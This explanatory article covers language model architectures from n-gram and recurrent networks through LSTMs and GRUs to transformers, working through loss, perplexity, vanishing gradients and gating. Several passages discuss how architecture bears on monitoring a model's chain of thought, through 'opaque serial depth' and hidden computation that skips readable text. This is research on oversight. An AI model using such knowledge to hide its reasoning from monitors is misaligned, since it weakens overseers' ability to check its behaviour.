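# Language model architectures from recurrent networks and gated recurrent units to transformers, and what they mean for safety

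## What a language model's architecture decides

A language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Nearly all current language models are neural networks, which are large collections of simple arithmetic units that multiply their inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights, and pass on the results. A network's architecture determines which operations run, in what order, and which numbers computed from earlier text each operation can use. Most large models today use the transformer, introduced in 2017. Recurrent networks, including the gated recurrent unit (GRU), came before it. They process text one piece at a time and carry a running summary forward. Recurrent designs returned to large models in 2025 and 2026.

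A language model's architecture matters to people who work on AI safety because it limits what the model can retain from earlier text and how much it can compute between writing one word and the next. Those limits affect how well outsiders can predict the model's behaviour, follow its reasoning and examine its internal workings.

### From text to probabilities

The first step cuts the text into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. English tokens mostly match whole words, but words in other languages are split into more pieces. The field's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example of a 12-word German title that becomes 27 tokens. Each token then becomes an embedding, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. The numbers work like coordinates, and training tends to place tokens with similar uses close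 together, so "sweet" is near "honey" and "candy" and some way from "soup".

The network's layers turn the embeddings into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the textbook's example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. To generate text, the software picks a token, often by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. If it picked "all", the next pass might give "the" a probability of 0.77. The loop stops when the network produces a special end marker. A model answers questions the same way, since an answer is a likely continuation of a question. Recurrent networks and transformers can both use this loop, but they compute the probabilities differently.

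### Loss and perplexity

The usual score for a language model is its loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions. For each token the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(correct token, given the tokens before it)

where T is the number of tokens. A model that gave the correct token a probability of 1 would pay nothing for it.

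*N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, illustrates the arithmetic with a toy case. A language has three words, "red", "blue" and "green", and the test text is "red red red red blue". Model A gives each word a probability of one third every time, so its loss is ln 3, or about 1.10, on every token and on average. Model B gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each. Its loss is only 0.22 on each "red" but 2.30 on "blue", for an average of 0.64. Perplexity is the same score on a different scale, e raised to the power of the average loss, which gives 3 for model A and 1.89 for model B. It is, in effect, the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between.

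Model B predicts better on average, even though its loss on "blue" is twice model A's. A low average loss can hide bad errors on rare tokens, which matters when forecasting failures.

If the test text appears in the training data, the model's loss on it will be misleadingly low. Losses are also hard to compare between models that split text into different tokens, because loss is averaged over tokens. Lower perplexity usually goes with better performance on real tasks, but does not guarantee it.

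Developers still rely heavily on the measure. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published the loss of the company's models on OpenAI's own code. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. If those are natural logarithms, the usual convention, the effective number of options fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki connects this seemingly small drop with the step from fluent conversation to groundbreaking results in mathematics.

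### Training, adaptation and the chain of thought

A new network starts with random weights, so its predictions are worthless until gradient descent improves them. The network assigns probabilities to each next token in a passage, and the training program computes a loss from them. Backpropagation then works back from the loss through every operation to find the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the cycle on the next batch of text.

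During training, the network always receives the true preceding text rather than its own earlier guesses, so the whole passage is available from the start. According to Aalto University's course notes *Neural Networks for Language*, a transformer can process all positions of a training passage in parallel, while an LSTM (long short-term memory, an older recurrent network) has to update its state in sequence. Both still generate new text one token at a time.

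Pre-training is this procedure on a very large body of general text, most of it from the web. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers and trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Nobody has to label the data, because the next token in the text is the right answer. Predicting it well requires a good deal of knowledge. For example, a network that reliably completes "The square root of 4 is" has learned some arithmetic.

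A pre-trained model continues text, which is not the same as doing what a user asks. When researchers asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a similar request about the theory of gravity. Developers therefore train the model further, in stages known together as post-training. In instruction tuning, they continue the same training on examples of instructions with good responses. In preference alignment, people or other models rank pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards the model for correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics.

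Reinforcement learning of this kind is especially useful for teaching models to write a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that appears as text before the answer. In one training problem, Herman gives the birds half a cup of seed every morning and afternoon in December, January and February, and the model has to work out how much seed he needs. A model with a chain of thought first writes that 31 + 31 + 28 makes 90 days, then that two half cups make one cup a day, and then answers 90 cups. Once "90" is in the text, it is part of the input for every later token, so the network can use it without recalculating it. The chain of thought therefore serves as working memory, and people or a monitoring program can also read it.

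### Telling architecture apart from everything else

Jurafsky and Martin explain all of pre-training while treating the network as a black box that takes in tokens and outputs probabilities. The box could contain a transformer, an LSTM or a newer state-space model, and the loss and training method would be the same. Architecture is the pattern of computation inside the box, which is chosen before training. Training then produces the weights, which depend on the data, on scale (the number of weights, the number of tokens and the computing power) and on post-training.

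Scale and architecture overlap a little. Layer count belongs partly to each, because adding layers makes a transformer bigger and also lengthens the series of operations that each token goes through.

It is easy to credit a model's architecture for improvements that have other causes. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same pre-training loss, though they came out almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Anyone who had compared the two models on exams and credited the improvement to a better architecture would probably have been wrong. The loss figures are open to dispute because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens in that period, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects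 that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. But the general point does not depend on these figures, since a chain of thought can greatly increase what a model can do without lowering its loss.

The clean way to test an architecture's effect is to train two architectures on the same data with the same computing budget, treat them identically afterwards, and compare the results. Outsiders cannot run this test on the leading closed models because their makers do not disclose the details of training.

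### Memory and depth

Most of the differences between designs that matter for safety are in the form of the model's memory of earlier text and in how many steps of computation, each depending on the one before, can run before readable text appears.

The simplest kind of memory is a short window. N-gram models, which dominated for decades, predict the next word from counts of short word sequences. *N-gram Language Models* shows how much even a little context helps. After training on 38 million words of the Wall Street Journal, a model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962 on unseen articles. A model that used one previous word had a perplexity of 170, and one that used two had a perplexity of 109. Early neural language models also used a short window. Gundersen's *A History of Large Language Models* illustrates the limitation with a line from Virginia Woolf, "Intellectual freedom depends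 upon material things". With a two-word window, "intellectual" is no longer part of the input when the network predicts "upon".

A recurrent network keeps a hidden state, a fixed-size list of numbers, and updates it after every token. It has no window, so no word drops out automatically, but everything worth keeping has to fit in the same space, whether the text is a sentence or a book. A transformer instead stores numbers for every earlier token and accesses them directly through an operation called attention, so its memory grows with the text. However, the Aalto notes warn that a model may handle a long text unreliably even when it can access all of it.

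A thousand people can add up a long column of figures quickly by taking a few each, but they can't speed up a calculation in which every step depends on the result of the one before. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), from Google DeepMind, uses the term "opaque serial depth" for the longest run of dependent computing steps a model can take without passing through readable text.

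In a transformer, information moves up through the layers and can return to the bottom only as a written token. The longest chain of calculation that doesn't pass through a written token therefore depends mainly on the number of layers and grows only slowly with the length of the text. In a recurrent network, the hidden state also carries information from one token to the next, so the longest hidden chain grows in proportion to the length of the text. The chain grows even faster if a transformer feeds its internal numbers back into itself in place of written tokens, because each step then adds a full pass through the layers. These lengths are upper limits, and a network that could carry out a long hidden calculation may never learn to do so.

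Because the measure depends little on what a model has learned, it helps to separate architecture from post-training. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a version that developers could determine before training starts from the architecture, the training recipe and the planned deployment. Ordinary post-training does not change this version, so it cannot detect when post-training has made a chain of thought illegible. Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the safety organisation Redwood Research, therefore want it to supplement direct tests of monitoring. They find that depth has grown slowly across openly available models in recent years. For closed models, outsiders depend on what companies disclose. After people raised concerns about the architecture of OpenAI's Astra, the company's chief scientist said that the depth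 of its frontier models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

### Three questions for safety

Scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, data and computing power, make loss fairly predictable. But Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear in advance which capabilities would appear at which loss, and expects more surprises as loss falls further. An architecture can change how quickly loss falls as a model grows. It may also affect which tasks a model fails at for a given loss, and average loss does not show this difference.

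Brown-Cohen and colleagues present an argument for optimism about monitoring written reasoning, which they take from a 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. The argument is that a transformer has to reason in text on sufficiently hard tasks, because it cannot do long serial reasoning any other way. This depends directly on the architecture, and recurrence weakens the argument. Even for a transformer, the argument establishes only that some of the reasoning has to pass through the text. Whether a reader can understand that text also depends on training.

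Some methods for reading a model's internals depend on particular parts of its architecture. Jurafsky and Martin describe work on attention heads, the components of a transformer that link one position in the text to others. Some heads link the object of a sentence to its verb, and others link a mention of a person to an earlier mention of the same person. A purely recurrent network has no attention heads, so researchers have to look for the same information in its hidden state.

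The main designs appeared in this order:

| Year | Design |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Simple recurrent network |
| 1997 | Long short-term memory (LSTM) |
| 2003 | Neural language model with learned embeddings and a fixed window |
| 2014 | Gated recurrent unit (GRU); attention as an addition to recurrent translation networks |
| 2017 | Transformer |
| 2018 | Looped transformer |
| 2020 | Linear attention |
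| 2023 | Mamba, a state-space model |
| 2024 | Coconut, a transformer with hidden-state feedback |
| 2025 | Large hybrids of linear recurrent layers and attention |
| 2026 | Full-bandwidth transformer |

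## Simple recurrent networks, vanishing gradients and the LSTM

### The recurrent update

The simplest recurrent network updates its hidden state after each token with one formula:

h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_(t−1) + b)

Here x_t is the embedding of the token at position t, h_(t−1) is the hidden state after the previous token, and h_t is the new hidden state. W and U are tables of weights (matrices), and b is a list of constants. The network learns all three during training and uses the same values at every position. The function tanh squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. An output layer then turns h_t into a probability for each possible next token.

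Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained an early network of this kind to predict the next word in a stream of 10,000 artificial sentences, such as "woman smash plate". The vocabulary had 29 words. After each word, the network copied its hidden state into a set of "context units", which fed back into the hidden state together with the next word. (The squashing function kept values between 0 and 1, but the update was otherwise the same.)

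In this small language a woman eats only food, while a dragon may eat food, people or animals. To predict the word after "eat", the network therefore needs information about the word before it. A toy version with a single number as its hidden state shows how the update keeps that information. Suppose that U is 0.9, b is 0, and W x_t is 1.0 for "woman", −1.0 for "dragon", −0.5 for "eat" and 0.3 for "cookie". The state starts at 0. After "woman" it is tanh(1.0), or 0.76. After "eat" it is tanh(−0.5 + 0.9 × 0.76), or 0.18. If the sentence had started with "dragon", the state after "eat" would have been −0.83. Because the output layer receives a different number in each case, it can give "man" a lower probability after "woman eat" than after "dragon eat". If "cookie" comes next, the state becomes 0.43 in the first case and −0.42 in the second, so it still depends on the first word.

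Elman's network had 150 numbers in its hidden state. After six passes through the data, its predictions were close to the true frequencies of the possible next words. Elman then averaged the hidden states for each word and grouped the words by similarity. Nouns separated from verbs, and living things from objects, although the input codes carried no information about word classes. Tony Plate, a colleague, pointed out that words of the same class tend to follow similar words, so averaging over contexts could produce such groups even in an untrained network. Elman therefore advised checking the result on individual occurrences of each word.

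### Backpropagation through time

Elman's training method went back only one step. According to Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, it treated the copied hidden state as another input and did not send the error any further into the past. The network could use older information if its hidden state happened to carry some, but training did not directly reward storing a word for use ten steps later.

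Backpropagation through time does reward this. The training program treats the recurrent network as if it had a separate layer for every token, so a passage of 100 tokens becomes a network 100 layers deep. The program runs forward through the passage, computing the losses and storing every hidden state. Then it works backwards from the last token to the first, calculating at each position how much a small change in the hidden state would alter the later losses. Since all the layers share the same weights, W and U, the program adds up the contributions from all positions and makes one adjustment to each weight.

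The effect of an early hidden state h_k on a later one h_t passes through every state in between. By the chain rule of calculus, it is a product with one factor per step:

∂h_t/∂h_k = (∂h_t/∂h_(t−1)) × (∂h_(t−1)/∂h_(t−2)) × … × (∂h_(k+1)/∂h_k)

In the toy network each factor is U × (1 − h²), where 1 − h² is the slope of tanh at that step. For "woman eat cookie" the two factors are 0.87 and 0.73, and their product is 0.64. Raising the state after "woman" by 0.01 would therefore raise the state after "cookie" by about 0.006.

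### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Over two steps this loss of signal does little harm. Over 100 steps, a factor of 0.9 leaves 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, of the signal, while a factor of 1.1 multiplies it by about 14,000. The first is called the vanishing gradient problem and the second the exploding gradient problem. A word 100 tokens back has a usable influence on training only if the factors stay very close to 1 on average. *Machine Learning* (2025) notes that all deep networks are prone to both problems, because their gradients are also products over many layers. A recurrent network becomes very deep when the text is long.

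Sepp Hochreiter analysed the problem in a German diploma thesis in 1991. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) outlines the argument. Networks at the time mostly used the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 whose slope is never more than 0.25. Each factor along a path is a weight times a slope, so a weight has to reach at least 4 before the factor can reach 1, and training starts with weights far smaller than that. Larger starting weights do not help, because they push the units onto the flat ends of the curve, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows. Hochreiter explains in *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions* that larger training steps do not help either, because they leave the ratio between long-range and short-range signals unchanged.

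The gradient for each weight is a sum of contributions from near and distant tokens, and the near ones are much larger. The loss keeps falling during training, but the network learns mostly short-range patterns. This failure is also hard to diagnose. The lecture notes *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) point out that a gradient near zero could mean either that the distant word is irrelevant or that the network's current weights fail to capture its relevance.

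Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, found a conflict between storing information reliably and learning to store it. They tested a single recurrent unit that had to remember one bit. Inputs in the first few steps had to push its state above or below zero, and the state had to keep that sign through noise until the end of the sequence. A unit with a recurrent weight above 1 can do this because it has a stable state on each side of zero, to which it returns after small disturbances. But even when the weight was already suitable and training only had to find the right opening inputs, gradient descent rarely succeeded on long sequences.

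With a recurrent weight of 1.25, which Bengio and colleagues used in one experiment, the resting points are at about 0.71 and −0.71. The slope of tanh there is 0.50, so each step multiplies the signal by the weight times the slope, or about 0.62, and after 20 steps only 0.00007 of it is left. A resting point protects the stored bit by pulling nearby states together. The pull also wipes out the effects of small changes in the past, which gradient descent needs to compute how to adjust the weights. Bengio and colleagues proved that no network that stores information in resting states of this kind can both resist noise and pass back a strong gradient.

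Vanishing gradients may make a simple recurrent network's opaque serial depth much smaller in practice than its architecture permits. A recurrent network's hidden chain of computation can grow with the text, but a simple recurrent network gets almost no training signal for using the far end of that chain.

*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) extended the analysis to hidden states with many numbers, where each factor in the product is a matrix. The size of each factor is at most the most U can stretch a list of numbers, multiplied by the steepest slope of the squashing function. If this limit is below 1, the long-range signal must vanish. For tanh, whose steepest slope is 1, that happens whenever U shrinks everything it multiplies. A limit above 1 makes explosion possible but does not guarantee it.

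### Gradient clipping

An exploding gradient is easier to deal with, because the training program can see it. Pascanu and colleagues picture the loss as a landscape with a steep wall in it. Gradient descent approaches the wall in small steps, meets an enormous slope and takes one huge step that may throw away much of what the network has learned. Their remedy, gradient clipping, limits the length of the step:

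if ‖g‖ ≥ threshold, replace g by g × threshold / ‖g‖

where g is the gradient and ‖g‖ is its length. With a threshold of 5, a gradient of length 500 shrinks a hundredfold and keeps its direction. Mikolov had earlier capped each entry of the gradient separately, which worked about as well.

When Pascanu and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of news articles, clipping lowered the loss on unseen text from 1.50 to 1.42 bits per character. It also lowered the loss on the training text, which suggests that clipping improved the training itself rather than only reducing memorisation.

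Clipping can't restore a signal that has vanished. In one artificial task, a network read a long string of symbols with an A or a B near the start and another in the middle, and had to report their order at the end. Training failed on strings longer than 20 symbols, with or without clipping. Pascanu and colleagues then added a penalty that discouraged the signal from changing size on its way back, and the network succeeded every time on strings of up to 200 symbols. On next-character prediction, the same penalty improved the loss only from 1.42 to 1.41, so success on artificial memory tasks is little help in predicting the gain on ordinary text.

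### The LSTM

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber changed the architecture instead. They began with a unit that feeds its value back to itself with a weight of exactly 1 and no squashing function. The unit holds its value indefinitely if it receives no new input, and every factor in the gradient product is 1. They called this the constant error carousel.

To be useful, the unit must receive information from the rest of the network and pass it on. But a fixed input weight cannot let in a relevant word and also keep out later, irrelevant ones, and a fixed output weight cannot expose the stored value when it is needed and hide it at other times. The LSTM therefore adds gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every token.

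The version of the LSTM now in general use has a hidden state h and a separate memory cell c, both lists of numbers. In the equations, σ is the logistic function and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each gate has its own weights.

The forget gate sets how much of each entry in the old cell to keep:

f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_(t−1) + b_f)

The input gate sets how much new information to let in, and a tanh layer computes the candidate values to add:

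i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_(t−1) + b_i)

g_t = tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_(t−1) + b_g)

The cell then combines old and new:

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t−1) + i_t ⊙ g_t

Finally, the output gate sets how much of the cell to expose as the hidden state, which feeds the prediction and the next step's gates:

o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_(t−1) + b_o)

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

Suppose one entry of the cell is 0.80 after the word "dragon", and the next token is unrelated to dragons. With a forget gate of 0.99, an input gate of 0.01 and a candidate value of −0.5, the entry barely changes, from 0.80 to 0.99 × 0.80 + 0.01 × (−0.5) = 0.787.

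The training signal survives for the same reason. The cell update is a sum, and along the direct path from c_(t−1) to c_t the gradient factor is the forget gate f_t, with no matrix U and no tanh slope. If the gate stays at 0.99, 37 per cent of the signal is left after 100 steps, and at 0.999, 90 per cent is left. At a constant 0.9, the fraction left would again be 0.00003. But the gate depends on the text, so the network can learn to keep it near 1 for information that later predictions need. The LSTM also avoids the conflict that Bengio and colleagues described, because a nearly closed input gate protects the stored value from noise without pulling it towards a resting point.

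The 1997 design had no forget gate. Its update was c_t = c_(t−1) + i_t ⊙ g_t, which gives a factor of exactly 1 but provides no direct way to clear the cell. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber noticed that a cell could drift to extreme values if its inputs were mostly positive or mostly negative, and in their experiments they reset the network after every sequence. Continuous text has no sequence boundaries at which to reset. In *Learning to Forget*, Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000) tested the original LSTM on unbroken streams of input, and it failed. With the forget gate added, it solved the same problems easily.

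In the 1997 experiments, the LSTM performed far better than simple recurrent networks. One task used two sequences that differed only in their first and last symbols. The last symbol always matched the first, so the network had to store the first symbol to predict the last. With a gap of 100 steps between them, a simple recurrent network trained with backpropagation through time never learned the task, while the LSTM learned it in every trial after about 5,000 training sequences. In a harder version with random distracting symbols, the LSTM needed about 30,000 sequences for a gap of roughly 50 steps and 49,000 for a gap of roughly 1,000.

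Hochreiter and Schmidhuber found that guessing weights at random solved several earlier tests of long memory faster than the algorithms those tests were meant to showcase. They mostly chose tasks where guessing was hopeless, which makes their comparison more convincing evidence about memory. The tasks were artificial, though, so the comparison does not measure performance on language.

Exploding gradients also remain possible. The hidden state feeds the gates, and the gradient along that route still passes through the matrices U at every step. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber cut off this part of the gradient, but standard training now includes it. *FlashRNN* (2024) presents software for training traditional recurrent networks quickly. The software can clip the gradient at every time step to prevent explosion, although the paper describes explosion as rarely a limitation in practice.

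### What the LSTM leaves unsolved

An LSTM still has to process a training passage in order, because its gates at each position depend on the previous hidden state. A developer can train on many passages in parallel, but extra processors do not reduce the time each passage takes.

The LSTM's memory still has a fixed size, so the network has to discard some details, and it has to set its forget gates before reading the text that will show which details matter.

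In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) measured how much of the preceding text LSTM language models used in practice. They trained a standard LSTM on each of two small collections, one of Wall Street Journal articles with 0.9 million training tokens and one of Wikipedia articles with 2.1 million. At test time they cut off the text beyond a certain distance and measured how much the predictions got worse. Perplexity came within about 1 per cent of its full-context value once the model was given 150 tokens of the Journal text or 250 tokens of Wikipedia, an average of about 200. These figures date from near the end of the period when LSTMs were the standard choice and do not describe current models.

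The LSTM's memory was uneven within that range. Shuffling all the words more than 50 tokens back had almost no effect on the loss, but replacing them with random words raised it. The model apparently kept a rough sense of the distant topic but lost the word order, which often determines who did what to whom. The useful range also varied by word, which an average over all tokens hides. Predicting "the" or "a" drew on only the last ten or so tokens, whereas predicting rare words benefited from more than 200. The LSTM could often repeat a word from the nearby text, but to repeat distant words it relied heavily on an added cache that stored earlier words outside the network.

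The experiment does not establish that the fixed-size state caused the 200-token limit. Khandelwal and colleagues also varied the size of the hidden state, the number of layers and the number of steps through which they propagated the gradient, which changed the model's overall perplexity but left the useful distance about the same. The limit could have come from weak long-range training signals, or from small collections of text in which distant words seldom help to predict the next one.

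## The gated recurrent unit

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler relative of the LSTM, with two gates instead of three and no separate memory cell. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) introduced it in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, a paper on translating English into French. They wanted a unit that could hold information like the LSTM but was easier to compute and program.

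Many translation systems at the time relied on a phrase table, a list of English phrases with possible French equivalents and a score for each pair. Cho and colleagues trained one recurrent network to read the English phrase and another to produce the French one (the encoder–decoder design), each with 1,000 of the new units. They added the probability the networks gave each French phrase to the table as an extra score. This raised the system's BLEU score from 33.30 to 33.87. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

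That small gain is evidence for the phrase scores as a whole, not for the gates in particular. The only evidence Cho and colleagues report for the gates is that ordinary tanh units gave no meaningful results in preliminary experiments.

### How the gates work

At each token, the GRU computes two gates, a candidate state, and a new hidden state. The symbols have the same meanings as in the LSTM equations.

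The reset gate sets how much of the old hidden state goes into the candidate:

r_t = σ(W_r x_t + U_r h_(t−1) + b_r)

The update gate sets how far the hidden state moves towards the candidate:

z_t = σ(W_z x_t + U_z h_(t−1) + b_z)

The candidate is a simple recurrent update, except that the reset gate first scales the old state:

h̃_t = tanh(W_h x_t + U_h (r_t ⊙ h_(t−1)) + b_h)

The new hidden state is a weighted average of the old state and the candidate:

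h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_(t−1) + z_t ⊙ h̃_t

Suppose one entry of the old state is 0.8 and its candidate value is −0.5. With an update gate of 0.1, the new value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.67, so the unit mostly keeps its old value. With an update gate of 0.9, the new value is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.37, so the unit mostly overwrites it.

The reset gate controls how much the old state contributes to the candidate. In a network with a single unit, let W_h x_t be −0.55, U_h be 0.9, b_h be 0 and the old state be 0.8. If the reset gate is 0, the candidate is tanh(−0.55), or −0.50, and depends only on the current token. If the gate is 1, the candidate is tanh(−0.55 + 0.9 × 0.8), or 0.17. Closing the reset gate keeps the old state out of the candidate but doesn't erase it. If the update gate is also near 0, the old value passes to the next token almost unchanged. With both gates at 1, the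 GRU becomes a simple recurrent network.

Papers define the update gate in two opposite ways. The equation above follows *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014). Cho and colleagues instead multiply the old state by z and the candidate by 1 − z, as do many later papers. The two versions are equally powerful, but a gate value of 0.98 replaces almost all of the old state in the first and keeps almost all of it in the second, so anyone who examines the gates of a trained network has to check which version the software uses. Some versions also apply the reset gate after multiplying the old state by U_h instead of before. Chung and colleagues tried both in preliminary experiments and found that they worked equally well.

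If the update gate stays at a constant z, a fraction (1 − z)^n of an old value survives after n tokens. At z = 0.02, the half-life is about 34 tokens, and about 36 per cent is left after 50 tokens. At z = 0.1, the half-life is under 7 tokens, and only 0.5 per cent is left after 50. The training signal shrinks by the same factor on the direct path from one hidden state to the next, so an update gate near 0 counters the vanishing gradient in the same way as an LSTM forget gate near 1.

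Each unit has its own gates, so different units can work on different time scales. Cho and colleagues expected some units to reset often and follow short-range patterns, and others to hold their values over long stretches.

### The GRU and the LSTM part by part

| | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on to the next token | Hidden state and memory cell | Hidden state only |
| Keeping the old and adding the new | Separate forget and input gates | One update gate, which keeps 1 − z and adds z |
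| Past information in the candidate | The whole previous hidden state | The previous hidden state, scaled by the reset gate |
| What the rest of the network receives | The cell, after a tanh and an output gate | The whole state |
| Range of stored values | No fixed limit | −1 to 1 |
| Blocks of weights | Four | Three |

The single update gate has the largest consequences because it forces a GRU to give up part of the old value whenever it adds anything new. An LSTM can instead set its forget and input gates both to 1, keep a stored value of 0.8 in full and add 0.5 to get 1.3. A GRU's state always stays between −1 and 1, since it starts at 0 and each new state is an average of numbers in that range.

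The GRU is also smaller. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, each block has a million weights for the input, a million for the previous hidden state and 1,000 biases. The GRU's three blocks therefore have about 6.0 million parameters, and the LSTM's four have about 8.0 million. The GRU carries 1,000 numbers from one token to the next, while the LSTM carries 2,000, half in its hidden state and half in its cell. Researchers comparing the two can match the number of units, the number of weights or the size of the memory, but not all three at once.

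### Which one performs better

Chung and colleagues gave the networks they compared roughly equal numbers of weights. For music, they compared a network of 36 LSTM units with one of 46 GRUs and one of 100 simple tanh units, each with about 20,000 weights. For recorded speech, they used networks with about 169,000 weights each. The networks had to predict the next notes in four music collections or the next stretch of the sound wave in two speech collections.

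The three designs had similar test losses on music, and the simple network had the lowest on one collection of folk tunes. On speech, both gated designs did far better than the simple network. In the collection with 500-step sequences, the test loss was 2.70 for the LSTM, 3.59 for the GRU and 6.44 for the simple network. With 8,000-step sequences, the GRU had the lowest loss at 0.88, compared with 1.26 for the LSTM and 7.62 for the simple network. The GRU's better result there can't be attributed to sequence length alone, because the second collection also had far fewer recordings (800 against 7,230) and there was only one collection of each length. Chung and colleagues drew no conclusion about which gated unit was better.

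Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures*, searched for an architecture better than the LSTM or the GRU. Their program started from these two, made random changes to the equations and kept the best ones. It tried about 10,000 architectures and discarded most of them early because they failed a simple memory test. The remaining candidates had to add and subtract numbers with distracting letters mixed in, predict the next character of nested XML tags, and predict the next word of news text from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of about a million words.

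The results for the main designs and for LSTMs with one part changed were as follows.

| Design | Arithmetic accuracy | XML accuracy | News perplexity, 5 million weights | News perplexity, 20 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 29.5% | 32.1% | 123 | 97.7 |
| GRU | 89.6% | 46.0% | 108 | 91.7 |
| LSTM | 89.2% | 42.5% | 110 | 81.4 |
| LSTM, forget-gate bias of 1 | 90.2% | 44.4% | 110 | 79.8 |
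| LSTM without forget gate | 29.3% | 23.4% | 120 | 100.8 |
| LSTM without output gate | 86.7% | 42.1% | 111 | 82.3 |

The GRU did slightly better than the LSTM on news text with 5 million weights but much worse with 20 million. The larger models also used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to reduce memorisation, so these results don't show how much of the change came from size and how much from dropout. Either way, a ranking from small models would have misled anyone choosing a design for a larger one.

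The forget-gate bias is the constant b_f in the LSTM's forget gate. If training starts with small random weights and no bias, the gate starts near 0.5 and the direct training signal halves at every token, leaving about a thousandth after ten tokens. A starting bias of 1 raises the gate to about 0.73, which leaves about 4 per cent after ten tokens. Jozefowicz and colleagues found that this change closed most of the gap between the LSTM and the GRU where the GRU had been ahead. Gers and colleagues had recommended it when they introduced the forget gate, but many later users did not know about it. The halving cannot be the whole reason for the LSTM's deficit, though, because a GRU with small weights and no bias also starts with its update gate near 0.5.

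In the lower rows of the table, removing the LSTM's output gate, which the GRU lacks, did little harm, but removing the forget gate ruined performance on the arithmetic and XML tasks. Jozefowicz and colleagues call the forget gate unimportant for language modelling. That roughly fits the results for their small models, but removing the gate from the large ones raised perplexity from 81.4 to 100.8. The best new architectures from the search all resembled the GRU, and none beat both the GRU and the LSTM in every condition.

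Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey*, changed one part of the LSTM at a time. They compared the standard version with eight variants on speech, handwriting and Bach chorales, and trained each of the nine with 200 random hyperparameter settings per task, for 5,400 runs in all. One variant replaced the forget gate with 1 minus the input gate, the same coupling as in the GRU. Among the best tenth of runs, this change did not significantly affect average performance on any task. The variant still had a memory cell and an output gate, so this was not a test of the GRU itself.

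Removing the tanh between the cell and the output significantly hurt performance on all three tasks. Greff and colleagues suggest that the tanh stops very large cell values from spreading through the network, and that the GRU does not need one there because its state is bounded. They also found that the learning rate, the size of the training steps, accounted for more than two thirds of the variation in test performance. Poor tuning could therefore easily hide a difference between two gated designs or produce a false one.

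### Counting and unseen lengths

Two designs with similar average scores can fail on different inputs. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, found a task on which the GRU and the LSTM perform differently. The network has to determine whether a string consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. This set of strings, written a^n b^n, includes "aaabbb" but not "aaabb". A network that reads from left to right must keep count of the a's.

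An LSTM can keep the count in one entry of its memory cell by holding the forget and input gates at 1 and setting the candidate to 1 for each a and −1 for each b. That entry is 3 after "aaa" and 0 after "aaabbb", so the rest of the network only has to check that it is zero and that no a's are in the wrong place, and the second check takes no counting.

The same scheme fails in a GRU. Let the update gate be 0.1 and the candidate again be 1 for a and −1 for b. The first a moves the state from 0 to 0.1, the second moves it to 0.19, and the steps keep shrinking as the state approaches 1. The hundredth a adds only 0.000003, but the first b after it subtracts 0.2. Since a b does not cancel an a, the final state depends on the length of the string: it is −0.01 after "ab" but −0.77 after 20 a's and 20 b's. A smaller update gate makes the steps more even, but the same problem appears on longer strings.

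With unlimited precision, a network could represent any count as a number between −1 and 1. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so in very long strings, different counts can produce the same GRU state. The LSTM's ability to count "without bound" is an idealisation too. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to a counter has no effect once it reaches about 16.8 million, though few texts would reach that limit.

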